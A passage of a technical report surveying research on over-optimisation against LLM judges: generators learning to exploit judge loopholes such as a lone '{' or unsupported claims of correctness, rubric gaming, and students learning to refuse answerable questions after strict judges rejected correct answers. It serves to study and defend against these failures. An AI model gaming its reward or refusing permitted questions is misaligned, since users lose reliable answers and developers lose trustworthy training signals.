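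Noise does much less harm than the other three. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) includes a short calculation of its effect. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score one point above the mean are then, on average, half a point better than the mean, and noise accounts for the other half. Noise makes training less efficient, but under these assumptions a higher score still means a better answer on average. If quality falls while the score rises, the cause must be systematic error or noise that violates the assumptions.

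### The argument and its premises

The argument for expecting a judge's errors to grow in training has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The judge has systematic errors.
2. The generator sometimes writes answers that those errors favour.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever made them score highly.
4. Therefore the generator will write more and more answers of the kind the errors favour.

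Besides having the biases covered earlier, judges tend to be lenient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had several models check whether answers met specific criteria, and compared their verdicts with the majority vote of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On science answers, 19.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts wrongly credited a criterion and 4.4% wrongly withheld credit. For GPT-5, the rates were only 4.1% and 2.9%.

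A simple sum illustrates the third premise. Suppose 5% of a generator's answers carry a flaw that the judge always ranks first, for example a citation after every sentence whether or not the source supports it. Developers sample eight answers to each question and keep the judge's favourite. The chosen answer lacks the flaw only if all eight answers lack it, so the share of chosen answers with the flaw is

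$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

Selection has raised the share of flawed answers from 5% to 34%. The share would be 19% with four samples per question, as in Liu and colleagues' pipeline, 56% with the 16 that Zhang and colleagues used, and 96% with WebGPT's 64. If the generator learned to reproduce the chosen answers exactly, a second round of picking the best of eight would raise the share from 34% to 96%. These figures are upper limits, because real judges don't always rank a flawed answer first and generators don't copy their training data exactly.

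The result depends heavily on the second premise, because selection can amplify only flaws that the generator already produces. By the same calculation, a flaw that starts in 0.05% of answers would appear in only about 0.4% of the chosen ones.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a generator against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

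The curves have a regular shape. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained generator's answers have moved from those of the starting model. When the small model picks the best of $n$ answers, the gold score gained is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the small reward model and its data. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance nothing is left of it. For best-of-$n$ selection the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking the best of eight gives $d \approx 1.1$ and the best of 1,000 gives $d \approx 2.4$. For reinforcement learning, the formula is $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula on selections of up to 1,000 answers and then correctly predicted the curve for up to 60,000.

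Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same distance from their starting points. All of these results measure agreement with the gold model, which is also a trained model, so they can't reveal its errors.

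DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used human preference pairs, three DPO-style losses and seven values of $\beta$, which sets how strongly training holds the generator to its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

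With the values of $\beta$ that constrained the models least, the models were at their best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. This decline was not visible in the usual training statistics. For DPO, a model's accuracy at ranking the answers in preference pairs had little or no correlation with the quality of its own summaries. A developer of a RAG system who watches only the DPO loss could therefore train well past the best point.

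### Which loophole the generator finds

A judge may have dozens of loopholes, and a developer who cannot fix them all needs to know which ones matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training. Their judges compare an answer to a maths problem with the reference answer, and some accept output that contains no maths, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. Training can reinforce such a pattern only when the generator writes it and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

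$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate at which the generator writes the pattern} \times \text{judge's false acceptance rate}$$

The expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is the share of answers that contain the exploit, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it and by the 256 answers in each step. In one run, 2.13% of the generator's answers contained a boast about its advanced algorithms, which the judge accepted 61% of the time. Another 0.59% cited unnamed theorems, which the judge accepted 90% of the time. This gives about 3.3 rewarded exploits per step for the boast and 1.4 for the theorems. The generator exploited the boast first, although the judge accepted the theorems at a higher rate.

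Lyu and colleagues measured how often seven judges accepted each of 14 patterns on 471 problems. Their generator, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly ever produced these patterns, so they first added examples of them to its fine-tuning data. They made three versions of the data, so that each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. They then trained the generator with GRPO for 300 steps, using the judge's verdict as the only reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks.

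The generator exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false acceptance rate in six runs and the highest rate of being written in two, but in five it led on neither rate. Six further runs had only two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. The generator exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six. Patterns with more exposure also took over sooner, usually after the judge had rewarded them a few hundred times.

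Exposure's advantage over the acceptance rate is smaller at separating patterns the generator exploited from those it didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, exposure scored 0.974 and the acceptance rate 0.937. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In some runs, the generator later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how safe it was to train against. One judge, fine-tuned to verify maths answers, had an accuracy of 0.979 on the generator's own answers, against 0.933 for its base model. Yet the generator exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, and the base model in one of three. Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but much more likely to accept odd ones such as a lone "{", which it accepted on 63% of problems, against 13% for the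 base model. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the lone "{" on 85% of problems but hardly any other pattern on the list. xVerify, a judge with only half a billion parameters, accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no run against it led to exploitation.

### When the argument fails

The same experiments are strong evidence that training does not always find a judge's errors. Before planting, only 19 of the generator's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. In the three main runs without planted patterns, the generator did not exploit the judge in 300 steps, even though that judge was the most vulnerable of the seven. The second premise failed here because the judge had flaws, but the generator almost never produced the patterns that would trigger them.

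The generator also did not exploit the judges on easy problems, even with planted patterns. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same question, so a reward counts for more when it is rare. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, so an accepted exploit scored higher than most other answers. On easy problems, they accepted about two thirds, mostly correct answers, so an exploit gained little over them. Lyu and colleagues calculate that each accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much influence on the generator's training on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

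In RAG, the second premise holds more easily, because generators often produce the flaws that matter. A generator rarely writes a lone "{", but Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of the questions whose documents lacked the answer. If a judge accepted even a tenth of those answers, the generator would earn a reward for this flaw on about 5.7% of such questions. In the main maths runs, no pattern took over with an exposure below 0.75% of answers. That threshold comes from one small model and one training method, so it may not apply to RAG. Still, before training, a developer can measure how often the generator produces each common flaw and how often the judge accepts it.

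Wang and colleagues tested how quickly a generator finds a known bias. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's normal score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a fixed format, blessing phrases or praise of the answer itself. They tested each feature on instruction following and on health questions. The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It never did so for blessing phrases in instruction following or the fixed format in health answers, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced these too rarely to encounter the bonus.

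Exploitation began between 68 and 478 steps into training. It began earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good answers and later when the feature occurred mostly in bad ones, as self-praise did. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense, since ordinary training on quality also reinforces features that accompany good work. Citations and specific details are such features in RAG answers, so a bias towards them could take hold early and be difficult to notice.

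The damage varied with the bonus. On a health benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonus for certain words still raised it to 44.4, even though the model exploited the judge.

### Criteria that leave something out

Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and reward the generator for each criterion its answer meets. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on medical and science questions. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three frontier models checked the results but was not used in training.

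Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, the panel considered most of the generator's new credit undeserved. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge on medical questions.

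The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited the answer with something it didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. A RAG judge could make all three kinds. If asked whether an answer names the three parts of the anthrax toxin, it might accept an answer that names two, or one that discusses the toxin without naming its parts.

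Incomplete criteria remained a problem even with a better judge. On the medical questions, the panel of three models compared answers from the generator trained with the strong judge against those of the starting model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

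The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain and under 9% to what it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or long-winded. The trained generator wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. LLM judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones here is more convincing. However, Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and call the link between the weights and the decline a correlation.

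### Factual precision as a reward

If a factuality reward is the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, an answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while an answer with ten claims and one mistake scores 90%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the model learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Adding rewards for informative answers exposed a trade-off between the number of claims and their accuracy, and the paper treats the right balance as dependent on the application.

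A slightly different formula can have the opposite effect. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), the precision reward is the number of supported claims divided by one plus the total number of claims. One supported claim out of one scores 1/2 and ten out of ten score 10/11, so longer answers score higher even when every claim is supported. Training on this reward alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points and made the answers more detailed. But they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the starting model's, because some of the added facts had little to do with the question.

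Adding a judge's score for relevance largely fixed this. The trained model then won 54.4% of comparisons and kept almost all of the gain in precision. When the developers gave more weight to detail, the trained model made 88% more factual claims than the starting model, and its win rate fell back to 45.7%.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*) independently tested five such methods by retraining them on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None significantly improved on the untrained model in any of four tests, except in two cases on long answers. One method, built for short questions with known answers, produced one-word replies to prompts that called for long answers. Its training examples were short reference answers, and its reward model accepted any output that appeared within the reference answer, so both stages favoured brevity.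 Another method built for short questions produced long, imprecise answers to the same prompts.

Amatya and colleagues also retrained the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. They used only a tenth of the original training, so the result is weak evidence of how the method performs with full training. In their comparison, offline and online methods performed about equally well, and reward design mattered more than the choice between them. Developers therefore have little reason to expect offline training to protect them from a badly chosen reward.

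### Preference pairs with a hidden length bias

*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) is a small study that comes closest to the offline procedure in this report, though it concerns Chinese essays. Qian tried to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model write less like a machine. Three attempts based on speech failed: mixing phonetic spelling into the training text, giving the model a plan of pauses, and selecting texts whose computed speech rhythm resembled human writing. The last did well on its own metric, but a human rater preferred the selected text in 8 of 16 comparisons and an LLM judge in 9 of 16, about what chance would produce. A reward built from 18 measurable features of style also failed its final test.

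Qian then trained a model on a judge's preferences. The judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, first had to tell human from machine text, and got all 16 test pairs right. It compared each pair of essays in both orders, and Qian kept only pairs with the same verdict both times. After DPO on 89 of these pairs, the model stopped repeating itself, and its essays won 83% of blind comparisons with the original model's, counting ties as half.

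After DPO training on 240 pairs, the median essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs that passed the check, and the model learned to write shorter essays. Swapping the order of the essays had not caught this bias. Limiting pairs to essays whose lengths differed by no more than 30 characters did not restore the length, perhaps because the colloquial style the judge preferred also tends to be brief.

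The eventual repair was to add a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of the chosen essay directly:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{w}{|y_w|}\,\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen essay, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly the generator imitates it. The chosen essays were of reasonable length, so imitating them counteracts the push towards ever shorter text. With $w = 0.3$ the essays grew longer but lost the improved style. With $w = 0.1$ they kept the style and won 77% of comparisons with the original model's essays. Qian gives their median length as 213 characters in the text but 156 in a table, so it is unclear how far the length recovered. The final comparisons cover only 24 pairs of essays from eight prompts, and the same judge that labelled the training data chose their winners.

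### How much applies to offline RAG training

None of these experiments trained a RAG generator offline on pairs that a fine-tuned judge had labelled. The table shows what they did instead.

| Study | Task | Training | Source of the labels or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | General instructions | Best of $n$ and online PPO | Reward models that imitate a larger one |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Summaries | Offline DPO and similar losses | People |
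| Lyu and colleagues | Maths with reference answers | Online GRPO | LLM judges |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Instructions and health questions | Online GRPO | LLM judge with an added bias |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medical and science questions | Online GRPO | LLM judges with rubrics |
| Qian | Chinese essays | Offline DPO | LLM judge |

The results on exposure come entirely from mathematics and online training, and nobody has repeated them on RAG pairs. In online training, each rewarded exploit makes the next one more likely. A fixed set of pairs prevents this feedback loop unless developers sample and label new answers.

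Offline training still includes the first round of selection, as the calculation with eight samples showed, and both offline studies in the table found that generators got worse with too much training or biased pairs. Developers who train offline can also check the pairs before training. Counting how often a feature appears in the chosen and rejected answers would expose many biases. In Qian's data, comparing lengths would have shown the 68% imbalance before the essays collapsed.

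### Remedies and the failures they address

The usual safeguard against over-optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty protects less well against simple biases. In the 2024 DPO study, the models held closest to their starting point relied most on length, perhaps because it is the easiest feature to learn with a small change. Penalising length did not prevent over-optimisation in that study either.

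Early stopping addresses the later part of the curve, where quality falls, but the developer needs a signal other than the judge's own score. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that this score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, long after the panel's had peaked. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The generator writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and one then measures how probable it finds those same answers without the rubric:

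$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

The log-probabilities are averages per token. A $\Delta$ near zero means that the generator now writes much the same way without the criteria in its prompt as with them. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. Wang and colleagues instead had an LLM agent compare early and late outputs in the training logs. The best version of this agent found the start of exploitation in all six runs, usually to within about 15 steps, while simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three.

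Patching a loophole makes the judge reject a pattern that it used to accept. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by blocking one pattern with a rule. When they blocked the pattern the generator had exploited first, the generator exploited another one instead, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. Blocking the pattern with the highest acceptance rate did not change which pattern the generator exploited, because it had been exploiting a different one. Developers therefore have to patch the patterns with the most exposure first, and measure exposure again after each patch.

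If the criteria leave something out, they have to change, because neither a patch nor a more accurate judge will help. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a reward for precision to the usual credit for covering the rubric. Each part of an answer must be necessary and factually correct, so padding no longer helps. The paper reports a better balance between coverage and overall quality than other rubric-based methods achieved.

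A fixed list of criteria can also go out of date, because a generator may develop habits in training that nobody foresaw. *DR Tulu* (2025) addresses this with criteria that change during training. Its model answers research questions by searching the web and is instructed to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence, so it is closer to RAG than most of the systems above. Mahmoud and colleagues list such updates among the fixes they have not yet tested against the decline they found. In an offline pipeline, developers could sample new answers from the trained generator between rounds, look for whatever it has started to overproduce, and add a criterion against it before the judge labels the next set of pairs.

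## How a judge's doubts become the trained model's refusals

A judge can reject good answers as well as accept bad ones. Such false rejections mainly slow learning in maths training, but they can do more harm in RAG, where refusing is right when the documents lack the answer and developers therefore reward it. If a judge keeps rejecting correct answers, the generator can score higher by refusing. Users then get "I don't know" for questions the system could have answered, which Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) call "known but refused" in *FAITH*.

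### When refusing pays

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) give a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for a refusal. If the judge accepts an answer with probability $p$, the expected reward for answering is $p$, which is higher than the reward for refusing only when $p$ is above 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) derives the same 50% threshold for a common alternative, which gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. If only correct answers were rewarded and nothing was penalised, a guess would never score lower than a refusal, and Dong and colleagues warn that such rewards may encourage guessing.

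What counts here is the chance that the judge accepts the answer, which can differ from the chance that it is correct. Let $c$ be the chance that it is correct, $f$ the share of correct answers the judge rejects, and $g$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

$$p = c\,(1-f) + (1-c)\,g$$

One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected 13% of the correct answers that an untrained Llama model gave and accepted 49% of the wrong ones. At those rates, answering is better than refusing whenever the chance of being correct exceeds about 3%, so the model should almost never refuse. At a much stricter setting, the judge rejected 56% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones. Even an answer that is certain to be correct then has only a 44% chance of acceptance, so the model would do best to refuse every question if the rejections were spread evenly across questions.

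The formula is only a rough guide to what training does. Yue and Vance, who trained with GRPO, found that expected reward alone did not explain the differences between their judges. *KARL* (2026) points out that when a GRPO group contains only rejected answers and refusals, the refusals score above the group's average however small their reward. It reports that Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the +1, −1 and 0 rewards, began refusing so often that it never recovered. Once every answer in a group is a refusal, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that other teams have run into the same "abstention trap".

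### Eleven rejected answers

Yue and Vance studied what a model learns from its grader and applies to new questions. In 814 runs, they trained two "student" models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". Each run used 750 questions from one of three datasets for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included the dataset's answer key, five reference-free judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

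The smaller judges estimate the probability that an answer is correct and accept the answer if that probability is above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that Llama learned to answer nearly everything. The team therefore also raised each judge's threshold until the judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained student's answers. On PopQA, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts 35% of them must reject at least 58% of the right ones, though judges can differ in which right answers they reject.

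For the Qwen judge, this meant a threshold of 0.98. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer. Seventeen of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of these correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers.

The team then asked the students for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day states, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all the present-day ones. Afterwards it refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Belgrade for Yugoslavia and Vienna for Austria-Hungary, but only 1% of the present-day ones. Across four judges at this strictness, Llama refused to name 89–98% of the former capitals it had known, and the Qwen student 53–82%.

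The judges' strictness explains part of the loss. When the team added random rejections to the answer key until the students refused about as often overall as those trained with the judges, the Llama student lost 50% of the former capitals and the Qwen student lost 19%. The rest of the loss came from which answers the judges rejected.

Training had changed whether the students answered far more than whether they could name the right capital. When the team blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases during generation, the Llama students trained with the Qwen judge gave the right capital in 94% of the cases they had refused.

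### Setting the twelve verdicts by hand

To test whether those few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts. They copied the list from another strict judge, Mistral-Nemo, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. The table shows the percentage of known former capitals that each student then refused to name, averaged over two runs.

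| Correct answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

The two Llama runs with no rejections refused 9% and 54%, so the averages are noisy. Even so, every run with all twelve rejected lost more capitals than any run with none rejected.

The effect does not require a strict grader. In a second test, the team copied the Qwen judge's verdicts at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. When all twelve answers were accepted, Llama refused questions on 5% of the former capitals it had known (0% to 13% across three runs), compared with 90% (79% to 100%) when all twelve were rejected.

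The students also refused questions about former capitals more readily than their judges rejected the answers. With the strict judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. With present-day capitals the opposite happened: the OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers, but the Llama students it trained refused only 5%. The reward rule may explain this, though the experiments do not establish it. A student that can recognise a kind of question but cannot predict the verdict on each answer gets the most reward by always refusing the kinds that the judge usually rejects and always answering the others.

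### Why accuracy and refusal rates hid the loss

In the second test, Llama refused between 6% and 8% of ordinary test questions whether the grader accepted or rejected the twelve answers. Its score against the answer key fell only from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100, and a developer who had trained just one version would have had nothing to compare it with. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would raise the overall refusal rate by just 1.5 percentage points.

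A strict judge also shifts refusals from some kinds of question to others. Across the three datasets, students trained by strict judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections at the same overall refusal rate. The totals were close because the judges' students refused more on the kinds of question their judge doubted and less on others.

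As with capitals, the strict judges had rejected many correct answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Of the new questions of this kind that the untrained Llama model had answered confidently and correctly, the Llama students of these judges refused to answer 83%. Students trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, and the model's refusals by kind afterwards. The first count needs no labels if it uses answers on which nearly all of the untrained model's samples agree, but it is not fully reliable. For Llama, it predicted fairly well which kinds the strict judges' students would refuse most (a rank correlation of 0.65), but the correlation was only 0.14 at the lenient threshold. A kind can also be too broad, as "capitals" was, because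 most of its training questions were about familiar countries.

### Why verdicts on single answers barely carry over

The same experiments gave more encouraging results for false acceptances. The table compares how much of a grader's effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones.

| What the grader did | Share carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen at random | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges usually reject | 9% |
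| Rejected correct answers, as strict judges do | 17–27% |
| Accepted wrong answers for being long | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to eight kinds of question | 77–87% |

If a judge wrongly accepts one date for one battle, the student can memorise the date, but this gives it nothing to apply to a question about another battle. Errors that follow a general pattern are easier to learn, because the student can recognise a type of question from its wording and can apply a habit, such as writing long answers, to any question. Most of the loopholes described in the previous section were general patterns of this kind, so these results do not make them any safer.

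Little of a grader's correct knowledge about individual answers passed to the student either. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with its untrained version, which answered every question 32 times and refused the questions where its answers agreed least. Both refused equally often. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, a difference that could be chance. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Training had mostly taught the students to act on their own uncertainty without 32 samples.

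### A majority vote of five judges

Letting several judges vote, in the hope that they make different mistakes, did not prevent these refusals. Yue and Vance trained students on the majority verdict of all five judges, which come from different developers, and set the panel to be as strict as a single strict judge. The panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states. After training, the Llama students refused 95% of the questions about former capitals whose answers they had known, and the Qwen students refused 85%.

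The vote failed because the judges rejected the same correct answers. When one of four strict judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

Taking a majority vote would not have helped here, even with fully independent judges. If each of five judges has a 30% chance of rejecting a correct answer, the majority rejects it only 16% of the time, but if each has an 80% chance, the majority rejects it 94% of the time. The strict judges rejected between 63% and 87% of Llama's correct answers about former states, so a vote would tend to reject even more of them.

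The panel was still better overall than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a developer could make it less strict without rewarding more wrong answers than a single judge would. At one such setting, it would have rejected two to four of the twelve answers, compared with four to eight for single judges that accepted as many wrong answers. Yue and Vance did not train a student with this looser panel.

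### Rewarding the student's own majority answer

Their other remedy needs no judge. Before training, the student answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agree, training treats that answer as correct. Otherwise, only a refusal earns a reward. Llama students trained this way refused questions on 11% of the former capitals they had known, and Qwen students refused 9%. On average, students trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key.

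The method works only if agreement among the student's samples is a good sign that the answer is right. On TriviaQA, when 20 to 25 of the Qwen student's 32 samples agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. Training on those answers left the student 3.4 points behind the one trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching samples fixed this, but finding the right threshold takes some labelled questions. Setting the threshold too high brings back over-refusal. When all 32 samples had to agree, Llama lost 59% of the former capitals.

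Stronger graders did better than the student's own vote. Students trained with Sonnet as the grader scored 2.0 points higher on average and refused no questions about capitals they had known. The vote is most useful to a developer whose only alternative is a reference-free judge about the same size as the student.

### Changing the reward for refusing

Developers can also keep the judge lenient and increase the reward for refusals. Yue and Vance tried this with a refusal reward of 0.85 and a version of GRPO that does not rescale rewards within each group. The students kept most of the former capitals, but the lenient judge still rewarded wrong answers. The Qwen student answered 33% of questions wrongly when trained with the Qwen judge, compared with 16% when trained with the answer key at the same refusal reward.

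Other methods set the reward separately for each question. *TIAR* gives a refusal a reward of $1 - 2\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, so the reward is highest on questions the model always gets wrong. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar rule for models that search for information, and adjusts the reward when a batch contains too many or too few refusals.

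If a biased judge supplied the verdicts, these rules would probably not stop the model from refusing a whole category of questions. A judge that rejects every correct answer to a question makes $\hat{p}$ zero, so refusing earns the maximum reward. The batch adjustment would not help much, because the total number of refusals can stay normal while the model stops answering one kind of question.

### What would carry over to RAG

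No experiment has yet tested whether a RAG judge's doubts spread in this way. A RAG judge can check answers against the documents, so it need not rely on its own sense of whether a capital is familiar. The closest evidence is from runs where the Qwen judge saw the reference answer. At its normal threshold, its students refused no questions about former capitals they had known. When Yue and Vance made the same judge as strict as the others, Llama refused about 73% of them. Giving the judge a text to check against may therefore not keep the generator from learning to refuse if the judge is too strict.

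A RAG judge's false rejections would also have to cluster in kinds that the generator can recognise. Yue and Vance tried only one task beyond short factual questions, a mix of harmless and harmful requests, and two judges' rejections of harmless answers did not cluster by category there. RAG answers could be different, because a judge that demands a literal match with the documents might reject most answers that combine two passages or draw a conclusion from one, such as the legal answer about the juror in an earlier section. The generator could then learn to refuse questions that require such reasoning.

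Generators can learn to refuse based on the type of question, even when the retrieved documents contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO. In one version of the training data, all the questions that needed several facts came with insufficient documents, and all the single-fact questions came with sufficient ones. After training on this data, Llama-3.1-8B refused 95.6% of the several-fact questions whose documents contained the answer, up from 6.5% before training. It also answered 83.2% of the single-fact questions whose documents did not contain the answer.

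Refusing was right on every several-fact question in training, so no judge had made a mistake. But a judge that rejected all correct answers to such questions would give the generator a similar signal. When Zhang and colleagues included each training question both with and without the evidence, Llama refused only 10.6% of the answerable several-fact questions. The shortcut did not appear in every model. Qwen3-4B refused fewer of these questions after the mismatched training than before it.

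The balance of answerable and unanswerable questions in the training data also matters. The models stopped giving correct answers altogether when trained only on unanswerable questions, and both Llama models answered every unanswerable test question when trained only on answerable ones. A mix close to half and half worked best. A false rejection has the same effect as moving an answerable question to the unanswerable side, so a set that looks balanced can still train the model to refuse too often.

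Offline training probably offers little protection. When Yue and Vance recorded a judge's or panel's verdicts once and reused them, the students could still lose the category. For the Qwen judge and Qwen student, the loss was 82% whether the verdicts were recorded or live. One pass through a larger set of questions also spread the judge's doubts about as well as five passes through a smaller one, so the students did not need to see a question repeatedly. But the students wrote new answers throughout training, so these results don't test DPO on fixed pairs. With fixed pairs, a judge's doubt can lead to refusals most directly when the judge prefers a refusal to a correct answer.

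General-purpose judges more often make the opposite mistake and prefer an invented answer to a proper refusal. Retrieved documents seldom correct this, because they rarely indicate that a question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found any such indication in only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Making the judge stricter is a natural response to invented answers, but it also led the students to refuse questions about former capitals.

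Whether a model refuses too often depends on the task. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given only irrelevant documents refuse questions they could have answered from memory. That is a fault in a general assistant but correct behaviour in a system that must answer from its documents. The student's own majority answer would also be a risky reward in such a system, since the student's samples might agree because it has memorised the answer or because they all follow the same misleading passage.

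The search system also affects how often a generator refuses. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about additions to the game Minecraft that were missing from the documents. In 38 of 40 configurations, retrieving five passages made models more likely to admit they did not know. Allowing up to two more searches made them less likely to admit it than a single search did in 30 of the 40. A generator whose refusals are well balanced with one search system may therefore need retesting with another.

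Some apparent refusals are false claims. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, one model answered that the item did not exist and therefore gave none. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error, because an item missing from the documents may still exist. A judge that accepted such denials as refusals would reward the generator for making unsupported claims.

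## When the judge that guides training also scores the result

After developers train a generator on a judge's verdicts, the cheapest way to check whether its answers improved is to use an LLM judge again. The evaluation is *circular* if it uses the same judge, prompts or criteria that developers used to build the system, or closely related ones. The evaluation of VERITAS, described earlier, is circular because the same judge both rewarded and measured faithful reasoning.

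The earlier formula for a judge's score helps explain the problem. Leaving out random noise, the measured gain from training is

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta r_{\text{true}} + \Delta B'$$

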